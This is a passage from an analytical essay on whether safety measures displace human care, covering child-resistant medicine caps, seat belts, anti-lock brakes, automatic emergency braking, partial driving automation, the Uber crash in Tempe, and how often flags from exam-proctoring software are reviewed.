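Deaths are rarer than poisonings but harder to overlook. Rodgers (1996), in *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs*, used a regression on yearly death rates for children under five from 1964 to 1992 to estimate what would have happened without caps. From 1974 to 1992 the death rate was about 45 percent below that projection, or about 460 fewer deaths (24 a year). In separate work on aspirin, Rodgers estimated that caps had lowered the death rate by 34 percent. CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* estimates that caps on aspirin and prescription medicines together saved about 700 children,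 after allowing for the general fall in accidental child deaths and for changes in consumption. CPSC administers the rule, so it has an interest in the result.

Viscusi and Rodgers can both be right. A cap that slows a child down may mean the child swallows three tablets instead of thirty before a parent arrives. Either would count as one poisoning, but the smaller dose may be less likely to kill. The two studies also used different baselines, and Rodgers's covered a much longer period after the rule. Viscusi's failure to find a significant fall in aspirin poisonings doesn't establish that there was none, and he wrote in 1985 that any benefit from the commission's rules was too small to estimate reliably.

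Rodgers's result for prescription drugs is more convincing than the one for aspirin, because most prescription drugs had no package limit like the one on baby aspirin. But better emergency treatment could also have reduced deaths. About 500 poison centres opened in the two decades after 1957, and from 1965 parents could buy ipecac, a syrup that induces vomiting, without a prescription. A general trend in accidental deaths would only partly reflect these improvements, because they didn't help children who drowned or were hit by cars.

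If both estimates are correct, however, the caps would have saved lives while causing many more nonfatal poisonings. Fatal poisonings were very rare. CDC's *Unintentional Ingestions of Prescription Drugs in Children Under Five Years Old* (1987) reports 39 deaths from drugs in 1983 and more than 60,000 reported ingestions of prescription drugs in 1985. Even at one death per 1,000 poisonings, Viscusi's 3,500 extra poisonings would mean three or four more deaths a year, compared with 24 fewer from prescription drugs alone.

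This distinction soon disappeared from the policy debate. Rubin, an economist who had worked at the commission, cited evidence in *Why Regulate Consumer Product Safety?* (1991) that aspirin caps "may have increased the number of deaths" by lulling consumers. The Wichita Liberty post reports the 3,500 extra poisonings as 3,500 child deaths a year. This is impossible, because all swallowed poisons killed 55 children under five in 1983.

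### Caps that failed and pills outside the bottle

Poisonings could also have stayed high because the caps didn't work well, even if parents were as careful as ever. Kresel, Lovejoy and colleagues (1982), in *Comparison of large and small child-resistant containers*, found that children had used their teeth to open a closed bottle in more than half of reported exposures to children's aspirin, compared with 5 percent for the larger bottles of chewable vitamins.

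Caps also wore out. In 1986, interviewers questioned families about some 2,000 prescription-drug ingestions and asked them to mail the containers to the commission. Of the 306 child-resistant containers that arrived, 65 percent no longer worked, often because dried syrup had built up on the threads or the closing mechanism had worn down. All of these containers came from families that had had an accident, so the failure rate among ordinary bottles was probably lower. In the same study, CDC reported that adults had not re-secured the cap in 18 percent of incidents and had kept the medicine in another container in 25 percent.

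Adults still bypass the packaging. *Circumstances Involved in Unsupervised Solid Dose Medication Exposures Among Young Children* (Maneesha Agarwal, Maribeth Lovegrove and colleagues, 2020) examined calls to five poison centres in Arizona, Florida and Georgia between February and September 2017. The study enrolled 4,496 callers, 62 percent of those eligible, who reported that a child of five or under had got hold of pills without supervision. In 51.5 percent of the 1,520 cases involving only prescription medicines, someone had taken the pills out of their original packaging, and two thirds of those pills were not in any container. Pills had been taken out of their original packaging in 25 percent of cases involving over-the-counter products that require child-resistant packaging.

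This is good evidence about how children get past the guardrail, but weak evidence of displacement. Parents who had moved pills to another container most often said they did it to remember a dose or to travel. Most loose pills were ones somebody had dropped, forgotten or put out to take. People did all of these things before there were safety caps, and the study has no earlier period for comparison. A share above half also doesn't mean that caps achieve little, because the better caps work, the larger the share of remaining exposures that bypass them. If children find loose pills ten times and a capped bottle 90 times, and caps stop them nine times in ten, they get loose pills ten times and open nine bottles. Loose pills then account for 53 percent of exposures, even though the caps prevented 81.

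Maneesha Agarwal and colleagues recommend packaging that stays child-resistant after an adult separates one pill from the rest, such as blister strips with perforations between doses. Grandparents' medicines accounted for 31 percent of the prescription cases, and when grandparents had moved pills to another container, more than half the time it was to help them remember to take them. They would still need a reminder after being told to be more careful, and a weekly pill organiser that a toddler can't open might provide one safely.

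### Spillover to products without caps

Viscusi's most important claim concerns products that the rule didn't cover. Locking a cupboard keeps children away from every medicine in it, not just the bottles with safety caps. If parents become less careful about locking it because some bottles have caps, children can more easily get at the medicines that don't.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can cancel the benefit. Suppose children try to get at medicines 100 times, half the time from bottles with child-resistant caps and half from ordinary bottles. Parents' precautions stop 80 percent of attempts, and a child-resistant cap stops 60 percent of those that get past the parents.

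| Poisonings | Before caps | Caps, parents stop 80% | Caps, parents stop 70% | Caps, parents stop 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped products | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Uncapped products | 10 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 20 | 14 | 21 | 35 |

A fall in parental precautions from 80 to 70 percent is enough to make children slightly worse off overall, although poisonings from capped products are still 40 percent lower than before.

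The last column raises a difficulty for Viscusi's explanation. If general carelessness alone had cancelled the benefit of an effective aspirin cap, poisonings from unprotected products should have risen sharply. The unexplained rise in analgesic poisonings was much smaller, about 14 percent above the level he would otherwise have expected in 1980. If parents relaxed equally about all painkillers, a rise of that size would cancel the benefit of a cap that prevented only about one aspirin poisoning in eight. Either the caps did little in ordinary homes, because children opened them or adults left them off, or aspirin poisonings did fall and his method missed it. A parent who leaves a cap off because it is stiff has also disabled the guardrail without necessarily trusting it.

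According to CDC's *Unintentional Poisoning Among Young Children* (1983), emergency-room visits by under-fives who had swallowed regulated products fell from 2.9 to 2.0 per 1,000 children between 1974 and 1981, while visits involving unregulated products rose from 3.2 to 3.3 per 1,000. Annual visits fell by 14,000 for regulated products and rose by 5,000 for unregulated ones, so poisonings fell overall even if spillover caused the whole rise. However, the data start two years after the aspirin rule and would miss any sudden change in 1972. They also combine painkillers with every other unregulated product, which could hide a spillover confined to medicines.

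### The lighter experiment

Viscusi and Cavallo (1994), in *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions*, later reported a field test of child-resistant cigarette lighters with 200 subjects. BIC, the manufacturer, commissioned the test partly out of concern that the lighters would have the same effect as the caps. Researchers placed the lighters in homes with young children in New York, Chicago and Memphis and surveyed parents before and after.

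Parents' ratings of the danger from lighters fell by 38 percent for child-resistant models, and their concern about safety fell by 37 percent. Nearly half thought that parents would be less careful about where they put these lighters. Viscusi and Cavallo used the relationship between perceived risk and precautions to estimate how much less care parents would take. Their estimate measures displacement more directly than the national poisoning totals do, but it still relies heavily on what parents said. They found no clear evidence that parents overrated the safety of the new lighters, so it may have been reasonable for parents to relax.

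The child-resistant lighters were also much harder for children to use. After a demonstration, 38 percent of the children could work an ordinary lighter and only 5 percent could work the child-resistant one. Children would have had to get hold of lighters more than seven times as often to cancel that advantage. Viscusi and Cavallo predicted that injuries would fall by 50 to 85 percent despite the reduced care.

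A national standard for lighters took effect in July 1994. Between the years before it and the years up to 2019, the rate of emergency-room visits for lighter injuries fell by 78 percent among children under five and by 37 percent among adults. Americans were also smoking less, which probably explains much of the adult decline. If the same change in lighter use would have reduced young children's injuries by 37 percent anyway, the remaining fall is about 65 percent, well within the predicted range. Spillover was less possible than with medicines, because the standard covered about 98 percent of the lighters consumers used. Injuries among children aged five to seventeen, whom the standard was not designed to protect, fell by half.

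## Safety devices in cars and the care drivers take

Before Viscusi proposed the lulling effect for medicine caps, Sam Peltzman had raised a similar idea about cars. In the mid to late 1960s the US government began to require seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels in new cars, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without such devices. Peltzman looked for that reduction in national death rates and didn't find it. The result he stated most confidently, which the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes, was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

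Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, explained this by risk compensation. Driving faster or less patiently shortens the journey but raises the chance of injury. Belts and padding make a crash less harmful to drivers, who can respond by driving a little faster without becoming reckless. If devices cut deaths per crash by a sixth, equivalent to the 20 percent figure, a rise of one fifth in crashes cancels the saving. The devices don't protect pedestrians, so they bear the full effect of the increase in crashes. Peltzman's yearly figures hinted at this pattern, with some occupants' lives saved and more pedestrians killed.

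Drivers supervise themselves, so driving more riskily often means supervising less. But Peltzman, like Viscusi after him, inferred behaviour from national totals. These mix new cars with older ones that lack the devices, so no one can tell from them which drivers were hitting more pedestrians. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that other researchers had found substantial reductions in occupant deaths from belts and the new designs.

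### Seat belts and anti-lock brakes

Seat-belt laws allowed a better test, because American states adopted them in different years. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws*, assembled yearly data on belt use and deaths for every US jurisdiction. If belted drivers take less care, deaths among pedestrians and others outside the car should rise with belt use. Cohen and Einav found no significant increase. Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the finding that the laws were associated with a 4 to 6 percent fall in occupant deaths between 1983 and 1997, and added data up to 2019. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, gives their updated estimate as a fall of 5 to 9 percent under laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt.

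Cohen and Einav estimated that seat belts save significantly fewer lives than the government had estimated. A gap like this can appear even if belts don't make anyone drive more carelessly. Suppose a belt halves the wearer's risk of death and a law raises belt use from 30 to 50 percent. If all drivers are equally likely to crash, deaths fall by about 12 percent. If the people who obey the new law are cautious drivers with half the average crash risk, deaths fall by about 6 percent, because the most dangerous drivers are still unbelted.

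The best-known evidence for compensation comes from anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking during hard braking so the driver can still steer. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, the German researchers Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested risk homeostasis, a theory that drivers adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches the risk they accept. If the theory is right, better brakes can't reduce accidents for long, because they don't change how much risk drivers accept. The researchers studied a Munich taxi company that had fitted anti-lock brakes to part of its fleet. The cabs had 747 accidents over three years, and the rate was slightly higher for those with anti-lock brakes, though the difference could be chance. Observers who posed as passengers noted sharper cornering and looser lane-keeping in the cabs with anti-lock brakes.

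On those figures, the drivers' behaviour cancelled out the entire benefit. But taxi drivers earn more by driving faster, so they have an unusually strong reason to use up a safety margin. In Ohio, researchers for NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, measured passing cars with a laser speed gun and traced their number plates to find out which had anti-lock brakes. Those cars were not going significantly faster than the rest.

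Anti-lock brakes could also fall short for mechanical reasons. Britain's Transport Research Laboratory (TRL) found more accidents among older men and women who drove cars with these brakes. It suspected that many drivers weren't getting the benefit, and one suggested explanation was that younger men are physically stronger. In crash records from five American states, cars with the brakes were 32 percent less likely to run into a car ahead on wet roads and 30 percent more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops in a shorter distance leaves less room for the driver following it, so in some cases the brakes may have prevented a collision with the car ahead but led to one with the car behind.

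Drivers seem to adapt more to a safety device when they can feel it working. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) compared taxi drivers with and without each device. Those with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely, while airbags made no clear difference. Drivers notice good brakes every time they stop hard on a wet road, whereas an airbag does nothing until a crash. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish road-safety research centre, reviewed several models of how people adapt to safety measures, including an index that James Hedlund proposed in 2000. Hedlund expected people to compensate more for a measure by taking risks when they notice it, when it affects how they drive, and when they have both a motive and the freedom to take more risk.

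There is therefore no typical share of a device's safety benefit that drivers lose by taking less care. Peltzman and the Munich trial found that they lost roughly all of it, while the belt studies found a real safety benefit and no clear compensation. A 2019 systematic review of bicycle helmets by Esmaeilikia and colleagues found that 18 of 23 studies did not support the idea that helmets make cyclists ride more dangerously, and only two clearly supported it.

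### Braking at the last moment

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is like an airbag in that most drivers rarely feel it work. Cameras or radar monitor the road ahead, and the car brakes by itself if a collision is imminent and the driver hasn't reacted. The driver still steers and controls the speed for the whole journey.

The largest study of AEB, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA. It matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers with police crash reports from 16 states. Cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 49 percent less often than cars without it. The reduction was 55 percent for crashes with at least a moderate injury and 42 percent for fatal or serious ones. The overall reduction rose from 45.5 percent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017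 to 51.6 percent in those from 2021 to 2023.

To account for how much people drove, PARTS compared how often a car hit the vehicle ahead with how often another vehicle hit it from behind. The second number should depend on mileage and traffic, not on the car's own AEB. The method would overstate AEB's benefit if cars that brake sharply get hit from behind more often, as cars with anti-lock brakes did on wet roads. But even if sharp braking increased rear impacts by 30 percent, AEB would still have prevented about a third of the crashes it is meant to prevent.

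These figures measure net safety for one kind of crash. If drivers tailgate more because they trust the car to brake, the figures already include the resulting crashes, and cars with AEB still have far fewer crashes of this kind. Inattention could also cause crashes that AEB doesn't cover, such as running off the road, and the 49 percent figure would not include those.

Insurance claims are useful evidence here because they include every kind of crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports a study of Mazdas by its sister body, the Highway Loss Data Institute. Front automatic emergency braking alone was associated with 13 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property and 9 percent fewer for injuries to others. If drivers had become so careless that other crashes cancelled the benefit, these claims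 would not have fallen. With the largest bundle of features, property claims were 39 percent lower, though cars with more features also had newer versions of the earlier ones. A feature that warns drowsy or distracted drivers added no measurable benefit.

None of this measures attention, so AEB may have displaced some care without anyone detecting it. IIHS (2026) reported in December that carmakers had met the last goal of their voluntary pledge to install AEB. Cars without it will become scarce, which will make future comparisons harder. PARTS already has to apply a correction to recent model years for this reason.

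### Steering that the driver must watch

Partial automation keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead for miles at a time, while the driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when the system can't handle a situation. The driver's role is then closer to the simulated cockpit task in which Parasuraman and colleagues found complacency.

IIHS (2024) describes a study in which its researcher Jessica Cicchino compared police-reported crash rates for Nissan and BMW vehicles in 17 states. Nissan Rogues with AEB had 49 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, and those that also had partial automation had 62 percent fewer. Cicchino concluded that something other than the automation probably explained the further reduction. It was just as large on slow roads, where drivers would seldom use the system and its lane centring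 works only behind another vehicle. It was also largest in the dark, and Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights. For BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on lane-departure crashes.

The PARTS results on lane-keeping fit this. Cars that warned of lane departures and nudged the driver back had 5.3 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes in which the car left the road. Cars that could also keep themselves centred in the lane continuously, which is the steering half of partial automation, had 4.4 percent fewer. The extra automation brought no visible further reduction in the total number of these crashes, although the estimated reduction in injury crashes was slightly larger.

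These studies would easily miss a moderate harm as well, because they don't record whether the system was on. Suppose drivers use partial automation for 5 percent of their miles and it doubles the risk of a crash during those miles. If those miles are otherwise as risky as any others, total crashes rise by only 5 percent. Cicchino reduced this problem by looking separately at interstates and similar roads, but even there many drivers steer for themselves.

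Attention is easier to study than crashes, and the evidence that automation displaces it is fairly direct. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports two month-long studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one, 29 volunteers driving a Volvo ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the company's Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted. Two of the three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month, and the third was distracted more than 30 percent of the time throughout. Drivers chose when to switch the system on, so the comparison isn't randomised, and they may have chosen easy stretches of road.

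The other study followed 14 people who were new to partial automation as they drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about 12,000 miles. The car issued a reminder when it didn't sense enough force on the steering wheel. Drivers received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles, and roughly half came when they had a hand on the wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26 percent and the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64 percent. Escalated warnings fell because drivers had learned to nudge the wheel in time, not because they were paying more attention. Around the reminders, they looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often than before.

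A small design choice may affect how willing drivers are to step in. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) found that drivers used to systems that switch off when the driver steers were less willing to steer or hold the wheel in difficult situations than drivers whose systems let them share the steering.

Inattention does the most damage when it coincides with a hazard the car can't handle. That happened twice in early 2024, when Ford Mustang Mach-Es running the hands-free BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles an hour, killing three people in total. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that neither the driver nor the car braked before impact in either crash. The cars' emergency braking probably couldn't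 handle a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. In San Antonio the driver was occupied with the car's screen, and the camera monitoring the driver's gaze restarted its timer after each brief glance at the road. In Philadelphia the driver was impaired, speeding and probably using a phone, so over-reliance on the system was one cause among several.

In both cases another driver just ahead had swerved around the stationary vehicle, though the driver in Philadelphia then lost control and hit a barrier. The hazards were visible to someone watching the road. The crashes show how little AEB helps when the driver has stopped watching for hazards it doesn't cover, though two cases can't show how often partial automation leads to deaths.

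### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data, an inward-facing camera and a simulation by Volvo.

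| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, with the pedestrian in an attentive driver's normal view |
| 2.5 | Volvo's own system, if active, would have sounded a warning |
| 1.4 | Volvo's own system, if active, would have begun to brake |
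| 1.2 | Uber's software recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes for one second |
| 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel |

The software changed its classification of the pedestrian several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Its designers also hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay because they worried about false alarms. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

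Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking was off because Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path, its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre, tested the same model at the same speed on a track, the car also either avoided an impact or hit at a much lower speed.

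An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and the NTSB concluded that she would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The actual operator spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the console, where she had put her phone. The phone's records showed that it was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

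Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other used a laptop to note unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver and installed a tablet that made the notes quicker to enter. The company told investigators that the change let it run more test cars.

Of these decisions and failures, the operator's inattention comes closest to displacement. The NTSB called it a typical effect of automation complacency, and she could hardly have watched a programme for a third of the trip if she had been steering. The software was an experimental driver, not a safeguard, but after 73 uneventful trips she may well have treated it as a safeguard. There is no record of how attentively she drove an ordinary car, so it is unknown how much her attention fell.

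Uber removed the second operator to get more test driving from the same staff. The tablet made this practical, but it didn't detect hazards, so it wasn't a guardrail. It also gave the remaining operator another reason to look away from the road. The second operator's main job had been taking notes, and they might have missed the pedestrian too. But the remaining operator probably wouldn't have streamed a television programme for 39 minutes with a colleague in the next seat.

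When Uber disabled Volvo's automatic braking, it removed a guardrail and relied on a person instead, which is the reverse of displacement. The one-second delay also relied on a person. Uber could justify holding back the brakes only if somebody was watching, yet it had cut the number of people in the car from two to one, and supervisors seldom reviewed the video from the inward-facing cameras. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rules, and Uber dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

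Uber resumed testing nine months later with two people in each car, Volvo's emergency braking switched on, and a camera that alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber had stopped its radar from conflicting with Volvo's by changing the frequency of its own units, so the two systems could have worked together from the start.

A company can remove the driver and still reduce crashes if the machine drives well enough. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* examined about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel, and puts their crash rate at 68 percent below that of human drivers. Unlike Uber's design, Waymo's cars don't depend on someone inside to notice a pedestrian in time.

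## Exam-monitoring software and who reviews its flags

Uber recorded its test drivers on video and seldom watched the recordings. Many universities have done much the same with students who take exams at home.

In an exam hall, proctors walk around the room. When students take an exam at home, a proctor can watch live through each student's webcam and intervene during the test, or software can record the session and flag suspicious moments for the teacher to review afterwards. Some companies combine the two. At ProctorU, an American monitoring company, software flags possible problems, but since 2021 a trained proctor and one other person have had to confirm them before the instructor receives a report, according to Higher Ed Dive.

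Exam-monitoring software may block other browser tabs, but its flags, unlike a medicine cap, prevent nothing unless someone acts on them. The break-even formula assumes that the guardrail and the people can each catch a harm alone. With recorded exams, the software has to flag the cheating and a teacher then has to review the flag and recognise the cheating, so the share of cheats caught is the share flagged times the share reviewed times the share recognised. Suppose the software flags half of all cheats and teachers recognise 80 percent of the flagged cheats they review. If they review every flag, the university catches 40 percent of cheats. If they review 14 percent of flags, it catches fewer than 6 percent, and even software that flagged every cheat would raise that only to about 11 percent.

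### How a flag arises

Proctorio, one of the most widely used programs, runs as a browser extension. Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues describe how it works in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*. It monitors the webcam, the microphone and activity on the computer, and registers events such as looking away, leaving the room, a second face, noise, copying and pasting, or leaving the exam page. It also compares each student with the group, for instance on mouse movement or time taken. The software weights each kind of event according to the teacher's settings and combines them into a suspicion level from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counts as high by default.

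Teachers can change the weights even after the exam. When the researchers gave more weight to sound, one student's level for the same recording rose from 36 to 62.

The teacher should then open the recording, decide whether the flagged behaviour has an innocent explanation, and follow up if it doesn't. Chico State's *Proctorio Faculty FAQ* makes instructors responsible for this review. Texas A&M University-Commerce bars other teaching staff from reviewing the reports, which leaves all the work to the instructor of record. Flagged recordings often show no misconduct. The University of Iowa's *Sample Message* gives instructors a letter to send to students whose recording had a high suspicion level only because of sound in the room.

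### The 11 percent and the 14 percent

In May 2021, ProctorU announced that schools and testing bodies were reviewing only about 11 percent of the sessions its AI had flagged (ProctorU, 2021). It stopped selling monitoring that relied on AI alone and promised a trained proctor for every session. The company sells human monitoring, so the finding suited it, and the announcement gives no sample size or method. Other accounts describe the figure differently. ProctorU's chief executive, Scott McFarland, wrote in Times Higher Education that clients reviewed 11 percent of the sessions the company had recorded, which would include sessions without any flags. The digital-rights group EFF quotes a version that says about 10 percent of faculty members review the video.

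ProctorU blamed the workload, estimating that reviewing a one-hour exam for a class of 150 can take nine hours. That is less than four minutes per student, so a teacher working at that pace would still skip most of each recording. ProctorU also quotes guidance from two testing associations that recorded exams are an improvement on unsupervised ones only if somebody reviews all the videos.

ProctorU also cited a University of Iowa audit, which it said found that faculty had reviewed 14 percent of flagged sessions. EFF restated this as 14 percent of faculty members looking at their results. The Iowa Board of Regents' *Internal Audit Reports Issued* (2020) contains neither figure, only a recommendation to review Proctorio alerts consistently. *Iowa universities plugging holes in massive transition to online* (Miller, 2020), a newspaper report on the full audit, explains the number. The university's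 online-education office had offered to review alerts for instructors, but 73 percent of instructors declined. In their courses, 14 percent of alerts were reviewed, compared with more than 90 percent where the office did the reviewing.

The 14 percent is therefore a share of alerts, and only of those in courses where instructors had turned down help. If every course had produced the same number of alerts, the share for the whole university would have been a little over a third. The difference between 14 and 90 percent suggests that who is responsible for reviewing matters a lot, although instructors who declined help may also have cared less about cheating or set lower-stakes tests. Iowa responded by making central review the default.

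At Iowa, then, most alerts went unreviewed when instructors had kept the reviewing for themselves. The audit covered autumn 2019, so the pandemic's rush to online exams can't explain this. But neither Iowa's figure nor ProctorU's shows displacement, because neither has a baseline. If a course had previously set unsupervised online tests, reviewing 14 percent of alerts increased supervision. If the software replaced an invigilator in a hall, supervision fell steeply, but part of the fall came from moving the exam online. The figures also don't show whether students cheated more.

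A low viewing rate can also reflect screening rather than neglect. Critic's *ExamSoft Flagged 80% of Exams for Review Last Sem* reports on a New Zealand university that had asked ExamSoft, another monitoring company, to set broad criteria. ExamSoft flagged 6,670 of 8,188 exams as a result. Invigilators used ExamSoft's comments on the flags to choose 351 videos to watch, then investigated 13 cases further and confirmed ten. They watched about 5 percent of the flagged exams, less than half of ProctorU's 11 percent. Even with this screening, they watched about 35 videos for each confirmed case, which helps to explain why a busy teacher with no help might stop looking.

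### Students told to cheat

None of these figures show how much cheating the software misses. To find out, Bergmans and colleagues at the University of Twente gave a mock exam to 30 paid volunteers, all computer science students. They asked six to cheat by technical means of their own choosing and five others to act nervously. The cheaters used virtual machines (simulated computers hidden from the monitoring software), voice calls and WhatsApp. One photographed the questions and sent them to a friend.

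Proctorio flagged none of the six students who cheated and none of the 24 honest students. The lack of false flags is weak evidence of accuracy, because under the default settings nobody in the test scored above 51. The researchers then adjusted the settings, knowing who had cheated, but still could not move three of the six into the top fifth of scores, the group that another Dutch university recommends checking by hand.

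Staff members who didn't know the students' roles also reviewed the recordings. They caught one cheat, a student whom the software had locked out several times as she tried to switch screens, and wrongly suspected one honest student. They watched the whole video only if the software's suspicion level was above 30, and made a spot check if it was 20 or lower. A student with a virtual machine scored 13, so a reviewer made only a spot check. The reviewers also found whole recordings too boring to concentrate on, and the webcams didn't show what students were doing below chest height.

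With only six cheats, the detection rate is very uncertain. Software that caught a third of such attempts would miss six in a row about 9 percent of the time. The cheats were unusually skilled and could compare notes, and they faced no consequences if caught. Proctorio's spokesman pointed Motherboard to larger studies that covered more subjects. But the Twente team had asked for technical methods of cheating partly because an earlier informal test suggested that Proctorio could hardly detect ordinary cheat sheets.

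### Deterrence without detection

Most of the Twente students nevertheless believed that monitoring would prevent cheating. Bergmans and colleagues compare monitoring to a placebo, which works because people think it might. Studies of exam scores give this idea some support. Dendir and Maxwell followed two online courses from 2014 to 2019 and found that average scores fell by 10 to 20 percent after the university introduced Respondus Monitor, a program that records students through their webcams. Alessio and colleagues compared sections of an online medical terminology course and found that students without monitoring scored 14 percent higher and took twice as long.

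A drop in scores of 10 to 20 percent is large, and deterrence is the most likely explanation for much of it, but scores can also fall for other reasons. Alessio's sections grouped students by their main subject, so the groups may have differed from the start. Hylton and colleagues found a gap of only 3 percent and thought anxiety under monitoring might explain it. In an experiment by Karim and colleagues, 30 percent of people withdrew from a monitored test and 19 percent from an unmonitored one. Some who left may have planned to cheat, and others may have disliked being filmed.

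In-person proctors seem to deter cheating more than remote ones. Vazquez and colleagues studied 974 economics students. In a classroom course, students without a proctor scored 11 to 15 percent higher than those with one. Among online students, those without a proctor scored 5 percent higher than those monitored through ProctorU on one exam and 0.8 percent higher on the next. The small gap online could mean that monitored students still cheated, or that few unmonitored students did.

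Unreviewed flags could also eventually weaken deterrence. McFarland argues that students quickly work out that their teacher hasn't had time to watch the videos before returning scores the next morning. He has a product to sell, but his reasoning is sound if students learn in which courses cheaters are punished. The score studies don't test this, because none compares courses where teachers review flags with courses where they don't.

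### Acting on a flag that nobody checked

A teacher may miss cheating by ignoring a flag, or punish an innocent student by treating it as proof. The California bar exam suggests how often the second mistake could happen. ExamSoft's system flagged more than 3,000 people, over a third of test takers. On review, the bar cleared 98 percent of them and implicated 47. If it had punished everyone flagged, it would have punished more than 60 people whom its review cleared for each one it implicated.

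EFF argues that teachers have clearly been punishing students on unreviewed flags, "perhaps the majority of the time". The review rates don't support this, because a teacher who never opens the reports may never accuse anybody. McFarland acknowledges high-profile cases in which teachers misused AI-only monitoring and wrongly accused students, but gives no count. The risk is also higher for some students. EFF describes test-takers with diabetes who were told that a flag was unavoidable, and cites a researcher's finding that the face-detection model Proctorio used failed to recognise Black faces more than half the time.

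A trained proctor can dismiss many false alarms before they reach the teacher. ProctorU puts the reduction at 85 percent, and McFarland says faculty pay more attention to the flags that remain. EFF fears that teachers will instead trust the company's judgement and check even less. ProctorU's figure doesn't settle this because it doesn't measure how teachers respond to the flags they receive.

### Back to supervised rooms

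AI has since made it far easier to cheat in an unsupervised exam. *Scores Fell 50% When College Professor Made Students Take In-Person Final* (Austin, 2026) describes an economics course at Brown University in which students averaged 96 out of 100 on a take-home midterm, although the professor had made it harder than in earlier years, when averages ranged from 65 to 80. The professor suspected students had used AI and held the final in person, where the average was 48. Of the 27 students who dropped the course or missed the final, 22 had scored 100 on the midterm. Cheating may not explain the whole gap, since the two exams differed in content and time limits, but the absence of so many top scorers suggests it explains a lot.

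The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has more than 500,000 students worldwide, has largely stopped offering remote exams. Since March 2026 it has held its scheduled exams in centres, except in countries that have none, according to ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said that online safeguards could no longer keep pace with cheating methods, particularly those that use AI, according to Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards*.

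Pass rates changed little at the first sitting under the new rule. OpenTuition's *ACCA pass rates* for March 2025 and *ACCA pass rates March 2026 exams* show that the rate fell from 55 to 53 percent in taxation, rose from 49 to 50 in financial reporting and from 42 to 45 in performance management, and stayed at 50 in financial management. This is weak evidence against widespread cheating, because most ACCA students were already using centres. If a tenth of candidates had sat remotely and cheating had raised their pass rate by 20 points, ending the cheating would have lowered the overall rate by only two points.

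The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the LSAT, the main entrance test for American law schools, made the same move in August 2026. Krinsky reports in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security* that about 40 percent of candidates tested remotely before the change, but they accounted for most of the scores LSAC held back. Remote candidates were therefore at least one and a half times as likely as those in centres to have a score held. LSAC didn't name AI as the reason. The ABA Journal links the decision to scandals over organised cheating services in mainland China.

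Remote LSAT candidates already had human proctors watching in real time, so unreviewed flags can't explain why LSAC moved them. The more likely reason is that proctors can't see enough through a webcam, which the Twente reviewers also complained about. More diligent review would have helped at Iowa, but reviewers still can't see a phone held below the camera's view.

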